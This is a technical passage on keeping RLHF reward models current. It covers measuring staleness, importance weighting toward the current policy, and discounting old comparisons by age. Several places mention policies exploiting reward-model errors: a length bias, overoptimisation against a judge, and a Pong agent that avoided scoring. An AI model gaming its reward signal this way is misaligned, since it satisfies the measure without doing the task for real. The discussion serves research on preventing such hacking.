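The Llama-based reward models did very well at best-of-n sampling, where they chose among 16 responses from the starting policy. This is plausibly because best-of-n never changes the policy, so it can't move responses as far from those the reward model scores reliably. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model's family. A developer who moves the policy to a new base model but keeps the old reward model may therefore be scoring responses with a small bias towards the previous family.

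Some frozen reward models have held up well. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge calibrated on answers from four other models supplied the reward for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, over 100 training steps. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of overoptimisation. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen network to estimate whether answers were correct, and found no significant trend over 310 steps in how well the network ranked them.

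Both experiments used tasks with definite right answers, and both were short compared with several rounds of retraining. In the second, the policy's average score on four test suites rose only from 40.0% to 41.1%, so its answers may not have changed much. Variants that used a continuous score got worse later in training as the policy exploited a length bias. A frozen reward model can remain usable after a modest change in the policy, but these results don't show what happens after a new model generation or product feature.

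### How a team can measure staleness

**An accuracy matrix.** A team can hold out some comparisons from every round, keep a copy of each reward model and test every model on every round, as Nie and colleagues did. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy on round j of the model trained on data up to round i. For a later round j, the gap

A(j, j) − A(i, j)

measures how far model i has fallen behind. For Meta's September model on the December batch it is 74.2 − 57.5, or 16.7 points. Because model j also has more data, the team should train both models on equally many comparisons if it wants to isolate freshness.

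The matrix shows the combined effect of response shift, label drift and any change in prompts. To separate them, the team can score one frozen reward model on four test sets that change one of these factors at a time.

| Prompts | Responses | Labels | What a fall from the previous row suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Starting point |
| Old | Old | New | Label drift |
| Old | New | New | Response shift |
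| New | New | New | A change in prompts |

If the scores were 72%, 69%, 60% and 57%, label drift would account for 3 points, response shift for 9 and new prompts for 3. The last two drops could also occur because the paired responses are closer in quality and harder to rank. Scoring a freshly trained model on the same sets would help check this.

Measuring changes in a reward model's accuracy requires reliable test labels and enough test pairs. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. On test pairs with one randomly chosen label, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at most. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. A test set with one label per pair could have hidden nearly all of the improvement. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

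**Relabelling old pairs.** The relabelling check described earlier detects only label drift, and its results also give an estimate of how many preferences have reversed. Let a be the rate at which two judges from the same period agree, and m the rate at which new labels match old ones. If a fraction f of the pairs has had its preference reversed, and those pairs are otherwise typical, then

m = (1 − f)a + f(1 − a), so f = (a − m) / (2a − 1).

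With a at 77% and m at 71.6%, f is 10%. If the team knows a precisely, the standard error of f is about 2.6 points with 1,000 relabelled pairs and about 6 points with 200. Including some of the original judges in the relabelling would help distinguish a change in opinions from a change in who is judging.

To test whether an old round of comparisons still helps, a team can train one reward model on all rounds and another on all rounds except that one, then compare their accuracy on the newest held-out comparisons. Meta's table lacks this test. If accuracy falls without the old round, the round was still useful; if it rises, the round was doing harm, through outdated labels or misspecification. No change suggests that the round added little information, although its benefit and harm could also cancel out.

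Small benefits are hard to detect this way. On the trend Stiennon and colleagues found, removing one of four equal rounds of sound data would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point. If the models trained with and without that round ranked 10% of the test pairs differently, the team would need about 16,000 test pairs for a half-point difference to reach two standard errors. If including a harmful round lowered accuracy by five points, about 160 pairs would be enough. Leaving out several old rounds at once makes a small benefit easier to detect, and training each version more than once shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

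All three tests measure labels or rankings, and better rankings do not guarantee a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy was trained against a fine-tuned judge that reasons before giving its verdict. That policy reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same training step, a policy trained against the off-the-shelf version of the judge had a rating of 542. To find out whether old comparisons help its assistant, a team would therefore also have to train a policy with and without them and ask people to compare the results.

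## Importance weighting towards the current policy

When the labels on old comparisons still hold but the policy has changed, developers can correct the mix of responses without collecting new data by weighting each old pair in the reward model's loss. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce get larger weights. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira set out this method, called importance weighting, for covariate shift in 2000, and Ackermann and colleagues applied it to reward models in 2025. The mathematics is simple, but for language models the exact weights are usually far too uneven to use. In the main published experiment, the weights were so nearly equal that they can explain little of the experiment's success.

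### The weight for a pair

Suppose that the old policy produced both responses independently. The probability of drawing prompt x, responses y1 and y2, and a particular label is then

P(x) · π_old(y1 | x) · π_old(y2 | x) · P(label | x, y1, y2).

Under the current policy, π_now replaces π_old and everything else stays the same. Developers want the average loss under this second distribution but hold samples from the first. They can get it by multiplying each sample's loss by the second probability divided by the first, because

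sum of P_old × (P_now / P_old) × loss = sum of P_now × loss.

The prompt and label terms appear in both probabilities and cancel, which leaves the importance weight

w = π_now(y1 | x) π_now(y2 | x) / [π_old(y1 | x) π_old(y2 | x)].

If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to give y1 and three times as likely to give y2, the pair gets a weight of 6.

The label term cancels only if judges would still choose as they did before. After label drift, weighting can be harmful because it gives the most weight to outdated verdicts on the responses that the policy now produces. The prompts also have to come from the same distribution as before. Developers need each response's probability under the old policy, so they have to either keep the old checkpoint and its sampling settings or store the probabilities when they sample the responses.

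The old policy must also be able to produce everything the current one produces. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models satisfy this condition, since they give every possible response a positive probability. In practice, though, that probability can be too small to help. If the old policy wrote a certain kind of answer once in a billion attempts, a set of 100,000 comparisons will almost certainly not contain one, and developers can't put weight on a pair they don't have. Some sampling methods also exclude unlikely words altogether, which makes many responses impossible.

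In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the old policy never wrote 400 or 500 words, so no weights could have helped. Suppose instead that it wrote each of those lengths 5% of the time and 100, 200 and 300 words 30% of the time each, while the current policy writes 300, 400 and 500 words equally often. A pair with one 400-word and one 500-word response then gets a weight of 44, a pair with a 300-word response and a longer one gets 7.4, and any pair with a 100- or 200-word response gets zero. With enough data, the weighted fit has a slope of −0.97, which is the right answer for the current policy. But only about 650 of 10,000 old pairs help estimate that slope, because the rest have zero weight or two responses of the same length.

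### Effective sample size

Those 650 pairs are worth even fewer than they seem, because the 50 heaviest carry a third of the total weight. The effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²),

is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. It equals n when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single pair dominates. In the example it is about 340.

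For language models, the logarithm of w is a sum with one term for each token, the word fragments that models read and write. A normal distribution is therefore a reasonable first guess for log w. If it has mean m and variance s², then w has mean e^(m + s²/2) and w² has mean e^(2m + 2s²). Squaring the first and dividing by the second removes m and gives

n_eff = n · e^(−s²).

At s = 2, 10,000 pairs count as about 183.

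The variance grows quickly as the policy moves. Under the same normal assumption, s² is four times the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one, so an s of 2 corresponds to a divergence of only 1. Ackermann and colleagues plot divergences in the tens. At a divergence of 20, s² is 80 and the formula multiplies the sample size by about 10^(−35), so one pair would hold nearly all the weight in any real dataset.

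The strength of the KL penalty also shows how far the policy can move from its starting point. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the target of KL-penalized training as an exponential tilt of the starting policy, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the value Ackermann and colleagues used for two of their four language models, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by e^20, or nearly 500 million, before rescaling. Training normally stops well before the policy reaches this target, but exact importance weights also become useless long before that point.

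### Flattening, clipping and relative weights

Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. This shrinks s to ηs, so the effective sample size becomes n · e^(−η²s²). With s = 2 and η = 0.5, 10,000 pairs count as about 3,700 instead of 183. Flattening also introduces bias, because the reward model now fits a distribution somewhere between the old policy's responses and the current one's. At η = 0, all the weights are equal, as in ordinary training.

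Clipping leaves most weights unchanged and caps the largest. The table compares the two for 10,000 pairs with normally distributed log weights and an average weight of 1.

| s | Exact weights | Flattened, η = 0.5 | Capped at 10 | Share of total weight lost to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,679 | 7,788 | about 4,080 | 1% |
| 2 | 183 | 3,679 | about 1,540 | 28% |
| 3 | 1 | 1,054 | about 630 | 65% |

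At s = 2 the cap affects only 1.6% of pairs, but these are the pairs most typical of the current policy. The verl library for reinforcement learning with language models uses similar safeguards. According to its *Rollout Correction* documentation, it keeps every ratio between e^(−20) and e^20 to prevent numerical overflow, then applies a much lower cap, and can also discard samples whose ratios fall outside a chosen band. It applies these weights to policy updates, where the two policies are normally much closer than after a whole round.

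Relative weights change the denominator. They compare the current policy with a blend of the old distribution and the current one:

w_rel = P_now / [αP_old + (1 − α)P_now] = w / [α + (1 − α)w].

With α = 0.9, a weight of 1 stays at 1, a weight of 100 becomes 9.2, and no weight can exceed 10. The cap is smooth, so a pair with a larger original weight still has a larger weight after capping.

### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

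Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, collects comparisons once and reweights them as the policy changes.

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers, sample pairs of responses from it and have them labelled.
2. Train a reward model on the comparisons. All weights are 1 at this stage, because the current policy is the one that produced the data.
3. Train the policy against this reward model for 100,000 generated responses.
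4. Compute how likely each old response is under the new policy, retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the new weights, and return to step 3.

The KL penalty in each new stage now measures distance from the policy at the start of that stage, because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. The team also resets the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the reward the policy can expect.

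They prove an error bound for exact weights. Let θ_w be the parameters that weighted training finds, W the largest possible weight, C the largest possible loss on one pair and n the number of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_now(θ_w) − L_now(θ_now) ≤ 4W · R_n + W · C · √((2/n) ln(2/δ)).

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of reward models could fit random labels on n pairs. For the usual families it shrinks to zero as n grows, so weighted training approaches the best parameters for the current policy. Ordinary training on old data may not do so if the family is misspecified. The bound also grows in proportion to W. With the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments and δ at 5%, the second term alone exceeds C when W is above about 190, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

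In the experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled every pair by picking the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. The policies learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to answer short chat requests. Standard training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, except for the largest model, where it used GRPO, a related algorithm. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's response higher than a reference answer.

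| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, and the others come from single runs. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. They also appeared when GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, with win rates of 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%. In one longer run, a fourth stage added about three points and a fifth added almost nothing. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO. The method costs little compared with new human labels,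 whatever produces the gain.

### What produced the gain

The weights can't have had much effect. All the language-model experiments behind the table combined relative weights at α = 0.9 with flattening at η = 0.001. The relative weights can't exceed 10, and flattening reduces that limit to 10^0.001, or about 1.0023, so no pair's weight could be more than 0.23% above normal. A pair's weight would have halved only if the policy had become about 10^301 times less likely to produce that pair.

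The appendix results suggest that the two corrections are redundant, as the team says. With η at 0.001, the win rate was 74.4% with relative weights and 74.3% without them. The team suggests, as a guideline, that 0.001 roughly corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the ratios over a response's 106 tokens. But that mean would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times as large.

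Single runs of the two-stage method with larger exponents gave win rates of 70.0% at η = 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If weighting were responsible, the win rate should depend on its strength in some regular way. Instead, as the exponent increases to these values, the win rate falls, rises and falls again, by amounts that chance could explain. Even the largest exponent is mild, since it would leave an effective sample size of 93% at a KL divergence of 20.

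The moved KL reference is a better explanation. In the ablation described earlier, it produced most of the two-stage gain by itself, while resetting only the value network and optimiser added just 0.4 points. Retraining the reward model added another one to four points, which is close to the variation between runs. Moving the reference lets the policy travel further from its starting point, so Ackermann and colleagues tested whether weakening PPO's penalty would work as well. It helped but did not match the full method. They note that ProRL, a concurrent method, uses the moved reference by itself.

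No control run retrains the reward model with all weights equal to 1. A second reward model will make somewhat different errors from the first, even on identical data, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's errors may lose that advantage. Retraining alone could therefore account for the remaining points.

In later work from the same group, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B to summarise with a variant of GRPO and got a win rate of only 21.0%. Adding off-policy correction raised it to 57.6%. Training the original reward model for five passes over the comparisons instead of one, without correction, raised it to 63.3%. Both improved results come from single runs. Much of the apparent damage from stale responses may therefore come from undertraining the reward model.

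The effect of retraining frequency also fits poorly with the idea that fresher weights drive the gain. The team tried retraining after every 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 responses, and the longest interval gave the best final result. They attribute this to the value network being inaccurate for a while after each reset. That is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show a benefit from keeping the weights up to date.

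Only the two-dimensional simulation described earlier uses exact weights, and it shows that importance weighting works under severe misspecification. The language-model results are good evidence that the package as a whole works, but very weak evidence that the weights help.

### Whether weights survive long training

Even substantial weights may also have little effect on large networks. Weights matter when a model has to accept errors on some examples to avoid errors on others, but a network that can fit every training example doesn't have to make that trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other.

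In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the importance weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs early in training. After 1,000 passes over the data, the two were no longer clearly related. For each of 17 weightings, they combined nine networks by majority vote, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Individual networks with the same importance weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

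The explanation lies in the shape of the loss, which is the same logistic loss that reward models use. When an example's margin m is large, its loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w turns this into

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. This matters a lot when margins are around 2 and very little when they are around 100. Once a network has fitted every label, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, so the weights gradually stop mattering. For linear models, training then approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights, though removing examples can still move it.

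Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weighting. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also did so, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This is awkward for developers because the strength of their weighting then depends on a regularisation setting they chose for other reasons.

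Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the fading. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes from this line of work that weights can still improve generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) instead changes the loss. If the loss falls as a power of the margin, say 1/m², a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, however large the margins become. But a reward model trained this way would no longer estimate Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its scores would lose their usual meaning.

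The fading is probably a minor problem for most reward models. Ono and colleagues describe one to three passes over the data as typical, and human labels are noisy enough that a network can't fit them all in that time. With a single pass, the weight directly scales the one update each pair gets. Developers who train for many passes, which Ono and colleagues' results might encourage, have more reason to worry. Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, not by how likely a policy was to produce them, and nobody has yet repeated their test on reward models with substantial importance weights.

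### Comparisons from several past policies

Ackermann and colleagues assume that a single known policy produced all the data. A pool built up over many rounds contains pairs from several policies, and developers could compute each pair's weight against the policy that produced it. A better choice is to weight against the whole mixture. If policy j supplied a share p_j of the pairs, the weight is

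w = π_now(y1 | x) π_now(y2 | x) / [sum over j of p_j π_j(y1 | x) π_j(y2 | x)].

Suppose the first policy was very unlikely to produce a certain pair, the second was 100 times as likely as the first to produce it, and the current one is 200 times as likely as the first. If the pair comes from the first policy's batch, its weight against that policy alone is 200. Against an equal mixture of the first two policies, its weight is 200/50.5, or about 4, because the second policy's batch will contain many similar pairs. Similarly, the verl documentation notes that replaying stored data in policy training changes the effective policy that the ratios have to correct for.

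Mixture weights are especially useful when developers have also collected a new batch from the current policy. If that batch makes up a share p of the pool's n comparisons, the denominator is at least p times the numerator, so no weight can exceed 1/p. The effective sample size is therefore at least pn, the size of the new batch. With four batches of 10,000, one of them new, the effective sample size is at least 10,000, and it is larger if some of the older responses resemble current ones. Relative weights use the same formula but include a share for new data that developers don't have, which introduces a bias that mixture weights avoid.

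The bookkeeping is heavier because every response needs a probability under every past policy. For 100,000 comparisons from five policies, that is a million probability calculations, though each takes much less compute than generating a response. If the two responses in a pair came from different models, as they did for Llama 2, the denominator has to use the probability of that combination.

The weights can also target a mixture of policies. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a paper on online advertising, uses such weights to train one reward model shared by several candidate policies. A language-model developer choosing between candidates could do the same instead of training a separate reward model for each. The method targets only the part of the mixture that the logged data cover, so it too leaves gaps where no old policy produced the relevant responses.

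### When the old probabilities are unknown

Many preference datasets contain responses from human writers or from commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. Developers can then estimate the ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish old pairs from current ones. If they train it on equal numbers of each and it gives a pair an 80% chance of being current, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. With long responses, the classifier may give nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1, which again produces extreme weights. It may also rely on differences, such as formatting, that have nothing to do with quality.

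*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does not use ratios. Its method, DIAL, adapts a reward model trained on labelled old responses to unlabelled responses from the current policy, aiming to make it work the same way on both. In its experiments, adapting the reward model continually during PPO led to faster training and better results on a separate test set. DIAL assumes that the features that predicted preference in old responses still do so in new ones. If judges liked long answers only because those answers used to be more complete, matching the features of old and new responses would not reveal that length no longer indicates completeness.

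### Weighted Preference Optimization and its successor

Another way to handle unknown probabilities is to leave out the denominator of the importance weight. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Its method, Weighted Preference Optimization, multiplies each pair's loss by π_now(y1 | x) π_now(y2 | x).

They justify this by imagining that pairs are sampled from the current policy and only those already in the dataset are kept, with their old labels. Each pair would then appear in proportion to its probability under the current policy. This argument is correct if the pairs in the dataset are the only ones that matter. But if they are a sample of all the pairs the old policy could have produced, those it was more likely to produce are already over-represented, and dividing by the old probability corrects for this. Ackermann and colleagues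 show that omitting this division gives the right weights only if the old policy was equally likely to produce every response.

The two rules can rank responses in opposite orders. Suppose one response's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.02 and another's has stayed at 0.2. Importance weighting gives the first response 20 times the weight of the second, while Zhou and colleagues' rule gives the second 10 times the weight of the first.

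The probability of a whole response is tiny and depends heavily on its length, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They also adjust for the model's confidence by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point. If there are only two possible tokens and they are equally likely, both get a factor of 1. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.82 and the factors are 1.10 and 0.12.

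Zhou and colleagues trained on 63,000 comparisons of responses from other models and measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length and averaged over five runs. Weighting raised the win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. Without the confidence adjustment, Mistral reached only 22.0%. Adding the policy's own responses to the data made a larger difference, and plain DPO then scored 37.9% with Mistral. That dataset also contained new answers from GPT-4 Turbo and new labels, so the gain can't be attributed to the policy's own responses alone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their weights do not fully close the gap with on-policy data.

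Nearly all the benefit came from weighting by the rejected response. Weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. This is probably because DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which achieves little if the policy never produces them. Reward models have no such asymmetry, so the finding may not apply to them.

In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, Weighted Preference Optimization did better than DPO in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three, including both chat tasks. Their paper nonetheless describes the improvement over DPO as consistent. They used the version without the confidence adjustment, which was the only one with public code.

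Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, restore the denominator by multiplying the DPO loss by the full ratio for the pair, and they cap that ratio. Without the cap, this gives an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, provided the old and current policies can produce the same responses. They report less overoptimisation than with standard DPO, especially when the KL penalty is weak.

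Their explanation is more about the KL penalty than the labels. DPO has no explicit KL term, and its loss approximates one only while the policy stays near the model that produced the data. In a small example with four possible actions, they compared the direction of this implicit penalty with that of a true KL penalty. As the policy moved away, the two directions diverged and could even become opposite, while the weighted version stayed closely aligned with the true penalty. Weighting doesn't bring this benefit to a separately trained reward model, because developers apply the KL penalty directly when they train the policy.

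## Discounting comparisons by age

Importance weights can't correct for label drift, so developers who suspect this kind of drift can give older comparisons less weight instead. This requires only a date for each comparison, not old checkpoints or stored probabilities. But a date is a rough guide to whether a comparison is still valid, and most of the evidence for the method comes from drift that researchers introduced deliberately.

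### Windows and exponential discounts

A sliding window gives the newest w comparisons full weight and drops the rest. An exponential discount, the most common kind of recency discount, multiplies a comparison's weight by a constant γ, between 0 and 1, for each time step of its age. The reward model's loss becomes

L = sum over i of γ^(a_i) × [−log σ(r(x_i, preferred) − r(x_i, rejected))],

where a_i is the age of comparison i in time steps and the newest comparisons have age 0. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the training steps the same size. At γ = 1 this is ordinary training on the whole pool.

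If each time step has the same number of comparisons and the history is long, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) time steps' worth of data, or 20 time steps at γ = 0.95. The last column of the table gives the effective sample size, also in time steps.

| γ | Sum of weights | Age at which the weight halves | Weight at age 20 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.08% | 5.7 |
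| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 12% | 19 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 36% | 39 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 82% | 199 |

The effect of γ depends on the length of the time step. If a time step is a day, a γ of 0.95 halves a comparison's weight in two weeks. If it is a round, the same γ has little effect. With four rounds of equal size, it raises the newest round's share of the total weight only from 25% to 27%.

In the earlier example of label drift, discounting corrects the ranking sooner than a window with the same effective sample size, but the window eventually drops the old labels completely. The share of judges who prefer response A to response B fell suddenly from 80% to 30%, so the reward model ranks the pair correctly once the old labels hold less than 40% of the weight. That takes 18 time steps with γ = 0.95 and 24 with the equivalent window of 39 time steps. After 39 time steps, the window contains no old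 labels, while the discounted set still has 14% of its weight on them and gives A a 37% chance of being preferred instead of 30%. Simple pooling would take more than 150 time steps to correct the ranking if the pool held 100 time steps of old labels when the change came.

### An early window in Atari training

Modern RLHF has discounted old comparisons from the start. In the Atari experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the reward model trained continuously on a buffer of only the latest 3,000 labels. People gave about 5,500 labels per game, so by the end the reward model no longer trained on roughly the first 2,500. The team wanted new labels to keep enough weight as the total grew, because they could reflect a shift in distribution, in this case response shift as the agent kept reaching new parts of the game.

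This window covered a long stretch of training because the team requested labels less often as training went on. The rate was roughly proportional to 5 million/(T + 5 million) after T frames of training. If labelling had followed that schedule exactly, the last 3,000 labels would have covered more than four fifths of the training run. A window measured in labels, unlike one measured in weeks, covers a longer period whenever labelling slows down.

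The same paper tested what happens when all the labels come from the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, so they could not drift, and the failure was due to response shift alone. The result shows that the reward model needed new comparisons, but not that it had to forget old ones. None of the paper's six ablations changed the size of the buffer.

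### How long the memory should be

A short memory leaves too few comparisons to average out the noise, while a long one includes too many outdated labels. Suppose developers want to estimate one quantity, such as the gap between two scores, from the last w comparisons. Let σ be the noise in a single comparison and Δ the amount by which the true gap changes from one comparison to the next. The noise in the average is σ/√w. The average comparison is about w/2 comparisons old, so steady drift in one direction adds an error of Δw/2. The total is

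error = σ/√w + Δw/2.

The slope with respect to w is −σ/(2w^(3/2)) + Δ/2. Setting it to zero gives w^(3/2) = σ/Δ, so the best window is

w = (σ/Δ)^(2/3).

With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the best window is 100 comparisons. The error is then 0.15, with 0.10 from noise and 0.05 from drift. A window of 25 gives 0.21 and a window of 400 gives 0.25. Being off by a factor of two makes little difference, since windows of 50 and 200 both give about 0.17. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long and the error would halve.

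An exponential discount does equally well here. With a time step of one comparison and γ = 0.98, the average age is 49 comparisons and the effective sample size is 99, so the error is again 0.15. A discount of γ behaves like a window of about 2/(1 − γ) comparisons. Under slow, steady drift, developers can choose whichever method is more convenient.

The same trade-off appears for whole families of models. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise earlier work on binary classifiers. That work measures a family's flexibility by its VC dimension ν, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Using the last r samples gives a noise error of order √(ν/r) and a drift error of order rΔ, where Δ now limits how much the distribution can change at each step. The best window is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3),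 the formula above with σ = √ν. The error is then of order (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that order in the worst case.

For a flexible model with ν = 1,000 and Δ = 0.001, this error bound is of order 1, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would require drift of about one part in a million per sample. Large networks usually generalise much better than such worst-case bounds suggest, so the bound is more useful for showing how the window should scale than for setting its size.

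Developers rarely know Δ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal therefore give an algorithm that doesn't need it:

1. Start with the latest sample.
2. Compare the last r samples with the last 2r, using the largest difference between their averages over every function in the family.
3. If the difference is small relative to the noise expected from r samples, double r and repeat step 2. Otherwise, stop and use the last r.

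They prove that the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, and that it uses at least half of the data when there is no drift. Step 2 is practical for some simple families but not for a reward model with billions of parameters. Developers could approximate it by training one reward model on the last r comparisons and another on the last 2r, then testing both on the newest held-out comparisons.

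The theory also addresses a harder problem than most developers have. It allows the distribution to change after every sample. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), which refines the method for a different learning task, notes that the drift error can't be estimated from the data in that case. Developers who work in rounds collect thousands of comparisons under roughly constant conditions, so they can measure how much the distribution differs between two rounds.

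### Non-Stationary DPO

Son and colleagues applied exponential discounting to language models in a method called Non-Stationary DPO. They start from the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward depends on time, and fit the reward at the present time T with the discounted loss given above. So far, this is a way to train a reward model.

They then take the same step as ordinary DPO and replace the reward with one implied by the policy itself,

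r(x, y, T) = β log[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's, leaving the DPO loss with each comparison weighted by γ^(age). Developers who train a separate reward model can use the discounted loss directly, but the published experiments test only the DPO version.

Their theory covers policies in which each response's log-probability is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of d features. The weights θ_t of the best policy can change over time, and the variation budget B limits their total movement:

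sum over t of ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B.

The theory assumes that developers know B, that every time step has some comparisons, and that the starting policy covers the whole range of features. The recommended discount is

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)).

Faster drift lowers γ, which shortens the memory. More features raise it, because each one takes data to estimate.

The formula gives a sensible value for the team's synthetic test, which has eight features and 100 time steps. The best weights start at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and rotate to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). This is a quarter turn of a vector of length 2, so the total movement is 2 × π/2 = π. The discount is then 1 − √(3.14/800), or about 0.94, which gives a memory of about 16 time steps.

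It is less helpful for a language model. With 4,000 features and the same B and T, γ would be 0.997, giving a memory of over 350 time steps, more than three times the length of the whole history. Son and colleagues used 0.95 instead in their main language-model tests.

They prove that the policy's regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best policy's, shrinks in proportion to

d · √B · n^(−1/4),

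where n is the number of comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without drift, standard methods reach n^(−1/2). Halving the regret therefore takes 16 times as much data under drift, compared with four times without it.

Drift may cause less error than the n^(−1/4) rate suggests. If a fixed drift budget B is spread evenly over n comparisons, Δ is B/n and the error in the simple window calculation shrinks as n^(−1/3). *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes the same gap for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. For linear bandits, proofs for windows, discounts and periodic restarts all bound total regret at a rate of T^(3/4), or T^(−1/4) per step. The best possible rate is T^(2/3), or T^(−1/3) per step. An algorithm that restarts only when it detects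 a change reaches that rate, although its proof requires a fixed set of actions. The n^(−1/4) rate may therefore reflect the method of proof more than the discount itself, though bandit results don't transfer directly to a fixed set of comparisons.

### Tests with constructed drift

In the synthetic test, each time step had 20 comparisons. The weights stayed fixed for the first third of the history, rotated during the second and stayed fixed again during the last. Non-Stationary DPO and a sliding-window version of DPO both clearly beat ordinary DPO, which treats every comparison equally. They reached similar accuracy, but Non-Stationary DPO needed fewer training steps. Its accuracy stayed above 80% for every discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while the accuracy of the sliding-window version depended more on the length of the window.

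This tolerance is partly due to the design of the test. The drift ended 34 time steps before the evaluation, so any γ that put most of the weight on those steps trained the model mainly on correct labels. Even a γ of 0.97 puts about two thirds of the weight there. Drift that continued up to the evaluation would be a harder test of how to choose γ.

The language-model tests used Llama 2 7B and three datasets. The team assigned each comparison in the datasets to one of 100 time steps and then changed the labels.

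| Data | How the labels changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Gradually, from US opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Over 60% accuracy with the discount, about 55% without |
| UltraFeedback, general chat prompts | Suddenly, from one reward model's choices to another's, at step 51, 66 or 81 | Gaps of up to 20 points |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | From a helpfulness score to a safety score, suddenly or gradually | Better with the discount, by over 10 points for gradual drift |

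The largest gaps came when the labels changed late and nearly all of them flipped. If the labels change at step 81, 80% of the training data has old labels, and ordinary DPO mostly learns the old preferences. Discounting with γ = 0.95 reduces the old labels' share of the weight to 35%, which is low enough to put most flipped pairs in the right order but still leaves a lot of weight on wrong labels.

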